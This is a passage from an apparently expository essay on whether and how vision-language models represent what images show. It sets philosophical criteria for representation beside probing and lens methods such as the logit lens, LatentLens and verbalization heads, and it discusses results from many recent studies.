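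An ordinary VLM is a less clear case. Its developers typically compare its answers with reference answers that a person or another model produced from the same image. If the image shows a cardboard cut-out of a mug and the reference answer is "mug", answering "mug" counts as a success. Such training might select for states that represent mugs, or for states that represent what an annotator would call a mug. The two nearly always coincide in the data, so I doubt that the training history of most VLMs settles which one their states represent. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

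Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a model's representations may be partly or wholly alien, because its training was so unlike human learning. If so, "red mug" might be only the closest English phrase for what the direction represents.

### Harding's criteria as tests

Harding turns three conditions (information, use and possible error) into tests without first choosing a theory of content. The tests concern a property Z and a pattern of activations, meaning the states a model has across all of a task's inputs. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as strictly necessary and sufficient.

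The formal versions rely on probes. Let Z have the labels "mug", "jar" and "neither". Let p be the true probabilities of these labels for a given image, and let g(h) be the probabilities a probe computes from the state h.

**Information.** The pattern carries information about Z if and only if researchers can find a successful probe, one whose average error on new inputs is below some threshold. With cross-entropy as the measure of error, a probe's expected error can't be lower than H(Z | h), so

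I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − expected error of g.

In the example of 1,000 photographs, a probe for "mug" with an expected error of 0.2 bits would establish the full 0.27 bits.

**Use.** Researchers apply an edit *a* to the state that removes information about Z and leaves everything else alone. For every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the way later layers read Z, the edit must increase the uncertainty of the probe's prediction:

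H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

For every other property Y, the probes' predictions must stay almost the same:

KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The model uses the information on this input if and only if the edit makes its output worse "in an expected way". If the model gave "mug" 99 per cent before the edit and splits evenly between "mug" and "jar" afterwards, that is the expected way. If it switches to 99 per cent "mugs", the edit has probably disturbed information about number.

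**Misrepresentation.** Here the edit moves the probes' predictions towards the truth, again without changing other properties:

KL(p ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(p ‖ g(h)).

A model's internal visual state misrepresents something in an image if and only if editing the state towards what is actually there improves the output in an expected way. For example, suppose a model calls a jar a mug. If editing the state towards "jar" makes the model answer "jar", then the original state misrepresented the jar.

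No experiment can control for every other property, so evidence of this kind comes in degrees. Two properties, such as "mug" and "vessel with a handle", may also be so closely correlated in the training data that no edit can change one without the other. Harding allows that there may then be no fact of the matter about which of them the model represents.

The tests also assume a standard of correctness. Harding stipulates the task partly to avoid the debate about grounding. If the researchers' labels were "vessel" and "not a vessel", the response to the jar would count as correct. The tests can therefore detect an error relative to a proposed content, but they can't settle the disjunction problem on their own. They can also miss reliable misperception. If a model's states reversed left and right in every picture, probes trained on true labels would already make predictions that match p, so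 the edit would have no error to correct.

### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Coelho Mollo and Millière, like many philosophers, think that a state must be able to misrepresent in order to count as a representation. Harding includes this criterion because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue addressed to interpretability researchers, John and Steve complain that most work in the field doesn't deal with misrepresentation at all.

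Yetman leaves out the condition that links a representation's accuracy to success. Someone with an accurate map of Toronto will still get lost if they line up its compass rose backwards, and a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works for a driver who stays on the highways. So accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Yetman also argues that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false.

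The map examples count against a simple link between misrepresentation and failure, but they don't show that a map could be incapable of being wrong. The second example even depends on the map being wrong about the smaller streets. Yetman argues that a list of criteria for diagnosing representations needn't include misrepresentation, but every representation could still have accuracy conditions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's criterion redundant for its purposes, but it deals only with beliefs, which can be false anyway. A content specification gives a state accuracy conditions, so whoever writes one has to allow for error, whether or not misrepresentation is a separate criterion.

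Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain journeys between any two points in the city. Similarly, if a state represents the mug as red, this should help explain a VLM's answers to many questions about the mug's colour. Yetman requires that the information enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a causal role in that behaviour.

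### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from researchers using one word for different purposes. They distinguish three levels:

1. A state represents whatever it carries information about.
2. A state represents something if it carries information that is useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use.
3. A state represents something if the system actually uses it.

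At Level 1, our direction represents "mug", "mug or jar", and pixel patterns all at once. Level 2 narrows this down through assumptions about the task and about what later processing can use. These assumptions allow for misrepresentation. Suppose a state contains enough information to separate mugs from jars, but later layers can draw only a straight boundary between them. Some jars will fall on the mug side, and we can count those cases as misrepresentations. Level 3 replaces the assumptions about later processing with evidence of what the system uses.

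Higher levels aren't always better. An engineer building a new classifier on top of a VLM's states needs usable information, whether or not the original model used it. Level 3 also leaves out states that matter for learning but don't yet affect behaviour, like a phrase someone has memorised in a language they can't speak. But to explain why a VLM called a red traffic light green, we need to know what the model did with its information about the light.

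At a neuroscience conference in 2024, researchers asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representations and which they used when publishing. Some thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers believe more about the representations they study than their published evidence shows.

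I find the case for plural standards convincing when applied to the word "representation". Two researchers who disagree about whether layer 20 "represents" the mug may agree on every fact about the model, and they could discover this by saying which level each of them means. But the levels aren't interchangeable for someone writing a content specification. Level 1 can't account for error, and even at Level 3, as the frog example shows, knowing that a system uses a state may not tell us what the state represents.

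### What an experimenter has to show

The theories call for different evidence that the direction represents red mugs:

| Basis of content | What to show | What would count against "red mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The direction predicts red mugs in new photographs, including some with red jars | It predicts "red mug or red jar" better |
| Use | Changing the direction changes later processing in ways that fit mugs | The changes fit any red vessel |
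| Function | Training kept the response because it helped with red mugs | The response helped equally with red jars |
| Structure | Relations among many states match relations among many objects, and the model relies on them | The match is just as good with the objects rearranged |

An experimenter can do the work in the first two rows on a finished model. In tests of information, the choice of photographs matters most, because a test set without red jars can't distinguish "mug" from "mug or jar". Testing for a surface rather than a pixel pattern takes pairs of photographs in which the surface changes and the pixel pattern stays the same, or the reverse. Tests of use have to check both that the answer changes and that the changes are appropriate to mugs but not to other red vessels. Testing structural claims takes many objects and an independent reason to rule out rotated or mirrored matches.

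Function is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what happened during training and developers rarely publish all their training data. One could train small models with and without red jars in the data and check whether the direction develops in both. This would be good evidence about the small models, but applying it to a large VLM would require an argument that the large model learned in a similar way. Without such evidence, "red vessel" is a safer specification than "red mug".

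## Classifiers trained on internal states

Researchers most often test whether a VLM's states carry information about red mugs by training a probe, a classifier that takes those states as input. The probe has its own weights, and training it doesn't change the model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

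For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here w is a direction in the space of states h, b is a single number, and p is the probability the probe gives to "yes". With more than two labels, the softmax function replaces σ.

### A probe for "red mug present"

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs of tables, and 500 of them show a red mug. We run each photograph through the VLM and take h to be the average of its visual tokens at layer 20. We then fit w and b on 800 of the photographs to reduce the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. If w · h + b is 2 for a photograph, p is 0.88. The penalty, −ln q, is then 0.13 if the photograph shows a red mug and 2.13 if it doesn't.

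The probe's accuracy is the share of the other 200 photographs that it labels correctly. If it labels 180 correctly, that is 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But if only 20 of the 200 had shown a red mug, a probe that always answered "no" would also have scored 90 per cent.

The photographs without a red mug should include red jars, blue mugs, and blue mugs next to red bowls. Otherwise the probe could succeed by adding up separate evidence for "red" and for "mug". (Some researchers use binding probes to test such pairings directly.)

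The probe may also simply recognise a table if the same table appears in both the training and test photographs. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of images of workers and excavators, avoids this problem by keeping matched pairs of images together when dividing the data. *SpatialProbe* (2026) uses training objects and shapes that never appear in the test questions.

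### Why the probe is usually linear

Alain and Bengio found that linear probes do better on deeper layers, even though no layer can contain more information about the scene than the pixels do. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes got the category wrong 99 per cent of the time from raw pixels but only 31 per cent of the time from the last block. The network had put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's bytes. A person could recognise the lion in time to react only from the photograph, although the printout contains at least as much information.

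If a linear classifier can read a property from a state, that suggests the property is in a format later layers can use, because attention and feed-forward steps also begin by multiplying the (normalised) state by a matrix. If w · h separates red mugs from everything else, the next layer could compute much the same thing in one step, though its weights may not do so.

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states to predict which of two objects is closer to the camera. On rendered scenes, accuracy was 74.0 per cent just before the connector and 99.7 per cent just after it. The connector's only input is the encoder's vectors, so it can't have added information about depth, but it put that information in a format that was easier for the probes to read.

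Larger probes can read more complicated formats, but they don't always score higher. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a linear probe estimated depth from a vision transformer's states with an average error of 0.875 metres. A probe with 257 times as many parameters had a larger error, 0.92 metres, apparently because it overfitted. With a network whose weights were random, the error was about 1.1 metres.

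### What probes can read, and where

Zou and Marttinen averaged the visual tokens over each object to get c_A and c_B, and trained the probe on the difference:

p(A is closer) = σ(w · (c_A − c_B) + b).

For Qwen3-VL-8B, classifier accuracy on rendered scenes stayed above 97.3 per cent at every layer of the language model. On photographs, it ranged from 82.9 to 91.7 per cent. For the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B, accuracy was 66.0 per cent at the language model's input but close to 100 per cent after the first layer.

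Probes can also estimate quantities. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) used a linear probe to read the ground positions of 7,002 objects in rendered scenes. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-4B, R² was 0.93 for depth and 0.94 for left-right position, where 1 means perfect estimates and 0 means estimates no better than always guessing the average position. Depth was also readable at the last token of the object's name in the text, with an R² of 0.88.

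The choice of token position can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B for spatial relations. When they averaged over the image tokens, accuracy never exceeded 67 per cent. At the last prompt position, it reached 84.9 per cent for left or right, 94.1 for above or below and 77.2 for in front or behind. Accuracy there rose sharply between layers 16 and 24. Averaging over the image may mix information about objects that Zou and Marttinen's method keeps separate.

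The layer at which a property becomes readable also depends on how much processing the vision encoder has already done. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,840 body parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, in LLaVA models. It used the logit lens, which ranks words for each visual token with the model's own output layer and needs no trained classifier. The correct part scored about 80 per cent or more on average, on a logarithmic scale where 80 per cent corresponds to roughly eighth place in a vocabulary of 32,000.

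Takishita and colleagues then blocked the tokens over each part from receiving information from the rest of the image. Blocking this only in the language model made little difference, but blocking it in both the encoder and the language model lowered the scores sharply. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the language model made up most of the loss, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA recovered almost completely when they blocked just the encoder's last six layers. The more encoder layers they blocked, the later in the language model the part became identifiable. A low score at an early layer may therefore mean only that the model hasn't finished processing the image.

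### When the question comes first

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found that placing a question before an image changes the visual tokens. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as which shape is above a green square, then showed it an image of three coloured shapes. For each layer and task, they trained a probe on 1,000 images to predict whether a given object was the one the question asked about. Accuracy was near 50 per cent in early layers and peaked in middle to late layers. When the prompt was empty or only described shapes, accuracy stayed at chance. The probe therefore detected the object's relevance to the question, which isn't a property of the scene.

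Song and colleagues also measured how strongly the states encoded colours and shapes. To find a direction for red, they subtracted the average state of all objects from the average state of red objects, using images with no text before them. They then measured how far other states pointed in that direction. A prompt to focus on colour mainly strengthened the encoding of each object's own colour, and a prompt to focus on shape mainly strengthened the encoding of its own shape. In late layers, a question about one object strengthened the encoding of both its colour and its shape, while the encoding of colours and shapes absent from the image changed little.

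If a user asks about our mug before showing the photograph, the tokens over the mug may therefore point further in the red direction. This more plausibly reflects the mug's relevance to the question than a representation of a redder mug, so the accuracy conditions are probably unchanged.

### Predicting unreliable answers

Probes can also predict the model's own failures. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs factual questions about things in images, such as Stonehenge, without naming them. They kept only questions for which the model could identify the thing and could answer when the text named it. On average, the models answered 42 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 85 per cent when the question named the thing and the image was uninformative.

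The researchers then trained linear probes on the last position's state at layer 20 of LLaVA-Vicuna-7B to flag these failures. The probes were between 92.6 and 99.3 per cent accurate on four datasets, where always guessing the more common outcome would have scored between 53 and 81 per cent. On OKVQA, a benchmark of more varied questions, they were only 64.3 per cent accurate, compared with 51.3 per cent for guessing.

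A probe trained on three of the other datasets still helped decide which OKVQA questions the model should answer. With the probe, the model answered 66.6 per cent of them and got 39.2 per cent of those wrong, compared with 58.0 per cent answered and 42.1 per cent of those wrong with a method based on the probabilities of the answer's words.

These probes provide little evidence about how the model represents the picture. Correct answers tended to gain probability at earlier layers than wrong ones, so the probes may be detecting slow or weak recall of a fact rather than a visual error.

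### Properties that go together

A probe trained to predict one property may learn another that usually accompanies it. In photographs, distant things tend to appear higher up. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that the farther object was higher in 80.9 per cent of the depth questions in one benchmark, lower in 10.7 per cent, and about level with the nearer one in the rest. A probe that used only height, judging the higher object to be farther, would therefore be right on 88 per cent of the questions where the heights clearly differ.

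To avoid this, Zou and Marttinen trained their probes on scenes where neither height nor size predicted which object was closer. They also kept a probe direction fixed and replaced each image with a grey one. On photographs in which height was misleading, this reduced accuracy from 82.6 to 40.3 per cent, so the readout depended on the image.

Liao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B above-or-below questions with the real image and with a grey one. The model scored 58.5 per cent with the real image and 59.6 per cent with the grey one, although the probe had reached 94.1 per cent. They conclude that the probe was reading the model's default preference for "above". This seems incomplete, because a fixed preference is the same for every question, so a probe reading only that could do no better than always giving the more common answer, which would score 69 per cent. The probe must have used something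 that varied between questions, such as the image or the objects named in the question. Testing the probe on grey images would help show which it used.

Even a probe that depends on the image may reveal little about the model's processing. Dan trained the same kind of linear probe on exact pixel measurements of each object, without using the VLM, and got an R² of 0.87 for depth. A more flexible predictor reached 0.95 from the same measurements, slightly above the 0.93 from the model's states. Depth was easy to read from the states, but that isn't evidence that the model had worked out a better layout than the picture provides.

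### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling if the states preserve enough detail. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this ability with a *control task*, which trains the probe on random labels.

Suppose we have five photographs of each of 20,000 objects, half of which are red mugs. We toss a coin for each object and label all five of its photographs "heads" or "tails". We train on four photographs of each object and test on the fifth. An object's appearance has nothing to do with how its coin landed, so the probe can beat chance only by memorising which objects had which label. Here are some made-up results:

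| Probe | Accuracy on "red mug" | Accuracy on coin tosses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| Larger, non-linear | 96% | 92% | 4 points |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference *selectivity*. The larger probe's 96 per cent is weaker evidence about the VLM, because the probe does nearly as well on meaningless labels. They found a similar pattern when predicting parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

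Low selectivity can be caused by the states rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the states may encode what the control task requires. If visual tokens identify individual mugs very clearly, even a simple probe can learn the coin toss result assigned to each mug. High selectivity doesn't rule out that the probe relies on a correlated property, since a probe that reads height instead of depth may be highly selective.

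### Labels that describe the picture

A probe trained on true labels would hide a reversal of left and right in a model's states, and it can hide subtler distortions in the same way. Dan asked Qwen3-VL-4B to draw maps of scenes as seen from above, and the maps' depth relative to width was only a quarter of the true value. When a probe trained on the true positions decoded a map from the model's states, the proportions were almost exactly right. But as Dan notes, any decoder trained on the true positions would produce the right proportions, so the probe can't show whether the model represents the scene as flattened or just draws maps badly.

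Chalmers adds that the true labels are hard to get outside artificial settings such as board games. It is also unclear how to train probes for attitudes such as goals without independent information about the model's goals.

### Failed probes and wrong answers

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, with this much training data, couldn't predict the property from these states. The information may be at another position or in another format. At the last prompt position, Zou and Marttinen's probes were near chance at predicting which object in a rendered scene was closer, but probes on the same states predicted the letter of the correct option, A or B, with up to 91.3 per cent accuracy. Someone who had tried only the first kind might have concluded that no information about depth order had reached that position.

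*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the best type of probe differs between vision encoders. One non-linear probe recovered exact counts of objects by colour 61.7 per cent of the time before Qwen3.5-27B's connector and 65.0 per cent after it. The connector can't have added information, so the encoder's vectors must have contained more than the probe recovered from them. A probe's failure is more informative if the same kind of probe, trained on as many examples, succeeds on a similar property of the same states.

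A probe that scores well still needs to be tested on questions the model answers wrongly. Suppose a VLM answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about images correctly. A probe that only predicts the model's answer will score 95 per cent against the correct answers, about as high as a good probe for what is in the scene. The two probes' predictions differ only on the 50 questions the model answers wrongly.

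On rendered scenes where height was misleading, Zou and Marttinen's readout was right 99.0 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 42.8 per cent of the time. Even if all the readout's errors fell on questions the model got wrong, the readout would still be right on 98 per cent of those questions. Veikherman and colleagues developed VELens to bound how many of a VLM's errors occur when the right answer can be read from its internal states.

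A probe can answer correctly where the model answers wrongly, even if the model never worked out the answer. Dan trained a probe at the last prompt position to predict whether statements about a scene were true. The probe was right on 65.8 per cent of statements where the flat picture was misleading, excluding those about which object was closer, and the model was right on 51.0 per cent. A predictor that used only pixel measurements got 65.2 per cent, so the probe may have finished a calculation that the model never finished.

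## Describing visual tokens with the model's own words

A probe can only find the property it was trained to find, so one trained to detect red mugs won't reveal that the same states also carry information about ceramic or breakfast. A *lens* finds the words whose vectors in the language model are most similar to a given state. Lenses need no labelled photographs and anyone can read their output, but it is less clear what that output describes.

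### One procedure with different references

Krojer and colleagues point out that the common lenses are versions of one procedure. It starts with a state h and a list of candidate descriptions, each with a reference vector r_j of the same dimension as h.

1. Compute a score s_j = f(h, r_j) for every candidate.
2. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores.
3. Return their descriptions.

The *embedding lens* takes its references from the language model's input vocabulary, the vectors that represent pieces of text as they enter the model, and scores them by cosine similarity. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the output layer's vectors and scores them by the inner product h · r_j. Its top word is roughly what the model would predict next if processing stopped at that layer.

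*LatentLens* compares h with states from inside the language model. Researchers run a large collection of captions through the model and store the state at each word, at several layers. These states depend on context, so the state for "mug" in "a chipped red mug" differs from the one in "a mug shot". The lens finds the stored states, from any layer, with the highest cosine similarity to h and returns each word with its caption.

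In this made-up example, each vector has two numbers instead of thousands. The state over our mug is h = (2, 1), and the model uses the same vocabulary vectors at its input and output, as some models do.

| Reference | Vector | Inner product with h | Cosine similarity to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red", vocabulary | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.89 |
| "mug", vocabulary | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| "the", vocabulary | (4, −2) | 6 | 0.60 |
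| "mug" in "a chipped red mug" | (3, 2) | 8 | 0.99 |
| "bowl" in "a blue bowl" | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.00 |

With k = 1, the embedding lens returns "red", the logit lens returns "the", and LatentLens returns "mug" with its caption. The logit lens returns "the" only because that word's vector is long. All three words describe the same state, so a difference between them is not evidence that the model changed. The procedure has no minimum score, so it would return k descriptions even for a random vector.

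Because the output layer predicts the next word, the logit lens can also return a word likely to come next instead of one that describes the patch. When an image contained the printed word "couch", Krojer and colleagues found that LatentLens returned "couch" for that patch, while the logit lens could return "potato". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that image patches in late layers often decoded to commas, "a" or "in". After the researchers removed a direction associated with text in general, the patches decoded to words like "bench" and "refrigerator".

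### What LatentLens found

Krojer and colleagues tested the three lenses on 15 VLMs. Nine paired one of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) with one of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B), and in these they had trained only the connector. The other six were released models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The references came from 2.99 million short captions of image regions in the Visual Genome dataset.

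For each model and layer, the researchers sampled 100 image patches and asked GPT-5 to judge the top five words from each lens. They gave GPT-5 the photograph with a red box around the patch and its immediate neighbours. It could accept a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (a related idea or activity) or global (visible elsewhere in the photograph). A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of the five words. For LatentLens, they gave GPT-5 only the matched words rather than whole captions, which tended to distract it.

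Averaged over all models and layers, 68 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32 per cent with the embedding lens and 24 per cent with the logit lens. In the nine controlled pairs, LatentLens mostly stayed between 60 and 85 per cent at every layer, while the logit lens stayed below 25 per cent in early layers. With OLMo, the logit lens then rose to between 60 and 80 per cent in late layers. Veikherman and colleagues saw a similar change in single examples, where tokens over a plate decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. The LatentLens results suggest that the logit lens does badly in earlier layers because the output vocabulary is a poor reference for them, not because visual tokens acquire their meaning late in the language model.

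Scores for the released models varied more, from 86 per cent for Molmo-7B-D down to 33 to 35 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to *hub neighbours*, a few reference vectors that were nearest to most visual tokens whatever the image showed. They removed the hubs by rescaling each dimension of the visual and text states, using each group's own mean and spread. The affected models then scored roughly 50 to 80 per cent at all layers.

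Nearest-neighbour methods can also fail because visual tokens resemble one another. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (2026) assigned visual tokens to the nearest of several reference vectors and found that this method classified some informative tokens as empty. This probably happened because the tokens' similarity as visual tokens outweighed their differences in meaning.

The individual words are less stable than the share of tokens that are interpretable. When Krojer and colleagues retrained one connector with a different random seed, that share rose by 0.4 percentage points, but on average 2.5 of the top five words stayed the same. A content specification depends on the particular words, so they would need to be more stable than this.

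A model can also score high without describing pictures well. The pairs with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, wrote much worse captions than the others (4.3 to 4.5 on the ten-point scale, compared with 6.6 to 7.1), although their tokens were about as interpretable.

### Early visual tokens look like words in context

Visual tokens at the language model's input were most similar to text states from its middle layers. Krojer and colleagues call this the *Mid-Layer Leap*. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the input tokens' nearest neighbours came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest neighbours came from layer 16 whichever layer the visual token was from. All six released models showed some version of it.

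A plausible explanation is that the vision encoder has already mixed in information from across the image, so visual tokens enter the language model resembling words that the model has already processed in context. A text token enters as an isolated word, and the early layers add information from the words before it. By layer 4, the average cosine similarity between a text token's state and its own input vector had often fallen below 0.4, while visual tokens in the controlled pairs often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, visual tokens changed much more, and their similarity to their input fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

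The logit lens can also give a rough view of the encoder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, removed the later layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder, passed the output of the remaining layers through the connector and the language model, and decoded each patch at a late language-model layer. Words for local features, such as "fur" and "yellow", were most common when they kept about 15 encoder layers. When they kept more layers, object names such as "bear" replaced these words.

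Li and colleagues also used the decoded words to answer questions about whether an object was present. Accuracy stayed near or below the 50 per cent expected from guessing until about encoder layer 12. But developers train the connector on the encoder's final output, so the early states may contain information that the connector can't pass on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training a separate connector for each layer would be more rigorous.

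### How much the rules affect the score

Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, applied the logit lens to the last-layer states of 173,173 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and checked whether the words it returned named any annotated object in the photograph. With the full vocabulary of about 152,000 items, the top word did so for only 2.03 per cent of tokens, and at least one of the top 30 did so for 21.72 per cent. When they restricted the candidates to 176 object words, using the same states, the figures rose to 40.44 and 89.24 per cent.

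Some of the increase comes from having fewer wrong words to choose from. If eight of the 176 words name things in a photograph, thirty words drawn at random would include at least one of them 78 per cent of the time, so 89.24 per cent is less impressive than it looks. A single random word would succeed only about 5 per cent of the time, which makes 40.44 per cent stronger evidence. But many of these photographs contain people, and a lens that always returned "person" would succeed on every token in them. A fair comparison should include a fixed guess like this.

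A stricter definition of success can greatly lower a lens's score. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted the embedding lens as successful only if it returned the annotated name of the object at the token's position. Only about 2 per cent of the tokens inside objects' bounding boxes passed at the language model's input, and about 10 per cent after layer 7. This test probably understates what the tokens carry, because some tokens in a rectangular box cover background, and "cup" would not match the label "mug". They also found that about 40 per cent of visual tokens were nearly identical from image to image, and that removing them did not reduce performance. A lens still returns words for these tokens, often fragments such as "igh" or "jav".

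A token passes the LatentLens test if at least one of its five words is accepted, which makes the test much easier to pass. If each word independently had a 20 per cent chance of being acceptable, 67 per cent of tokens would pass (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). With a 10 per cent chance per word, 41 per cent would pass. The words a lens returns are rarely independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a score of 68 per cent is possible even if most of the returned words are irrelevant.

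Accepting abstract and global words also increases the number of tokens counted as interpretable. About 65 per cent of the accepted interpretations were concrete, 19 per cent abstract and 16 per cent global. A token over our mug would count as interpretable even if its only relevant word out of five were "bowl", because there is a bowl elsewhere in the photograph.

Krojer and colleagues found that 11.7 per cent of tokens were interpretable after only 100 steps of training the connector, which they describe as near-random. They also trained a VLM to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. It still scored about 38 per cent, higher than the average for either of the older lenses, and the accepted words were a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", that fit almost any photograph. LatentLens does clearly better than both baselines, but the 38 per cent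 suggests that zero is the wrong point of comparison. A more direct baseline would be to show GPT-5 the same five words beside an unrelated photograph.

### Heads that read text

Researchers choose the reference vectors in a lens, and the model may never compare its visual tokens with anything like them. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, instead built a lens from parts of the model that read visual tokens during normal use. They started with attention heads, the parallel units that move information between positions. They printed random English words on photographs, asked VLMs to transcribe the words, and scored each head by how strongly its output favoured the printed word.

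Replacing the outputs of the top-scoring 10 per cent of heads with their averages destroyed the models' ability to transcribe the words. Doing the same to an equal number of random late-layer heads did less damage. The top-scoring heads also process more than text. When Feucht and colleagues forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers". The researchers therefore call them *verbalization heads*.

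A head that attends fully to a state h adds W_O W_V h to the position that is reading it, where W_V and W_O are the head's own weight matrices. The *verbalization lens* sums these matrices over the selected heads and applies the logit lens to the result:

L = Σ W_O W_V, reading = logit lens(L h).

With this lens, relevant words appeared from layer 0. To test whether an object was present in a photograph, the researchers used the highest probability of its name anywhere in the image. This separated photographs with and without the object almost perfectly across the layers. The lens was much worse at locating the object. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between the highlighted tokens and the object's true region was 0.190 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.161 for the logit lens and 0.167 for random heads. One possible reason is that VLMs store general information about an image in arbitrary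 tokens. The word "mug" at a position is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a mug at that position.

On the same GPT-5 test, the verbalization lens scored about the same as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Hub neighbours had lowered LatentLens's scores on that model, so the later correction may remove much of the difference.

The stronger argument for this lens is that it shows what a visual token would provide to attention heads the model relies on. That is closer to evidence that the model uses the information, though the lens doesn't account for whether those heads attend to the token when the model answers a given question. Feucht and colleagues also ran the lens backwards to find directions for particular words, then used those directions to edit the visual tokens. After they replaced "tractor" with "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B described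 a revolver modified to resemble a classic car, and its description still included the wheels and the driver.

### The judge looks at the picture

To check GPT-5's judgements, Krojer and colleagues annotated 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84.4 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

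A kappa of 0.68 implies chance agreement of about 51 per cent here. The agreement between GPT-5 and the human annotators is good evidence that GPT-5 can identify whether words fit a photograph. Because both judged the words against the same photograph, their agreement provides no evidence that the words fit the model's state.

The difference matters when the state is wrong. Suppose the visual tokens represent an orange mug as red. A lens that returns "red" describes the state correctly, but the judge will reject the word. The judge will accept "orange" from another lens, even though that lens may only have picked up leftover pixel information that later layers ignore.

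If both lenses were tested on 100 photographs of mugs, and the model's states represented the colour correctly in 95, the lens that always describes the state correctly would score 95 and the one that always matches the photograph would score 100. The judge would rank the worse lens higher because of the five photographs where the state is wrong, which are the ones where we most want to know what the model represents.

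The scores can still support the claim that the states encode information about the photographs. A lens has access only to the state and a fixed set of references, so if its words fit the photographs much better than chance, the states must carry information about what the photographs show. To say what the states represent, one also has to assume that the states are usually right about the photographs.

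Lenses also have an advantage over probes because they aren't trained on correct labels for the scene, so they don't learn to undo a systematic reversal. If a VLM's visual tokens over red mugs resembled its text states for "blue", a lens would return "blue" for every red mug. GPT-5 would reject each of those words, but a researcher who read through the rejected words would see the pattern. The failures therefore deserve as much attention as the successes, especially when the same wrong word recurs.

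A rejected word can also come from a hub neighbour, a prediction of the next word or a gap in the captions. Comparing the lens's output with the model's answers helps distinguish these causes from misrepresentation. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 500 photographs and applied the logit lens to the regions it attended to most as it named each object. When it correctly named a suitcase, those regions decoded to "suit" or "lug", pieces of words such as "suitcase" and "luggage". When it named a mobile phone that wasn't there, the attended region was a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to "phone".

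If the visual tokens had misrepresented the patch as a phone, we might have expected the lens to return "phone". It didn't, which suggests that the error arose later, when the model used the tokens. For about a third of the invented objects that Wang and colleagues analysed, the model still named the object after they masked the regions it had attended to. Its attention then moved to other regions, which could decode to things that really were in the photograph.

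However, the logit lens misses a lot, so the model could have represented a phone in a form the lens doesn't detect. A fairer test of any lens would use only photographs that the model describes wrongly, and check whether the words the lens returns match the scene, the model's answer or neither. Even a match with the wrong answer wouldn't show that the state caused that answer.

### What the captions leave out

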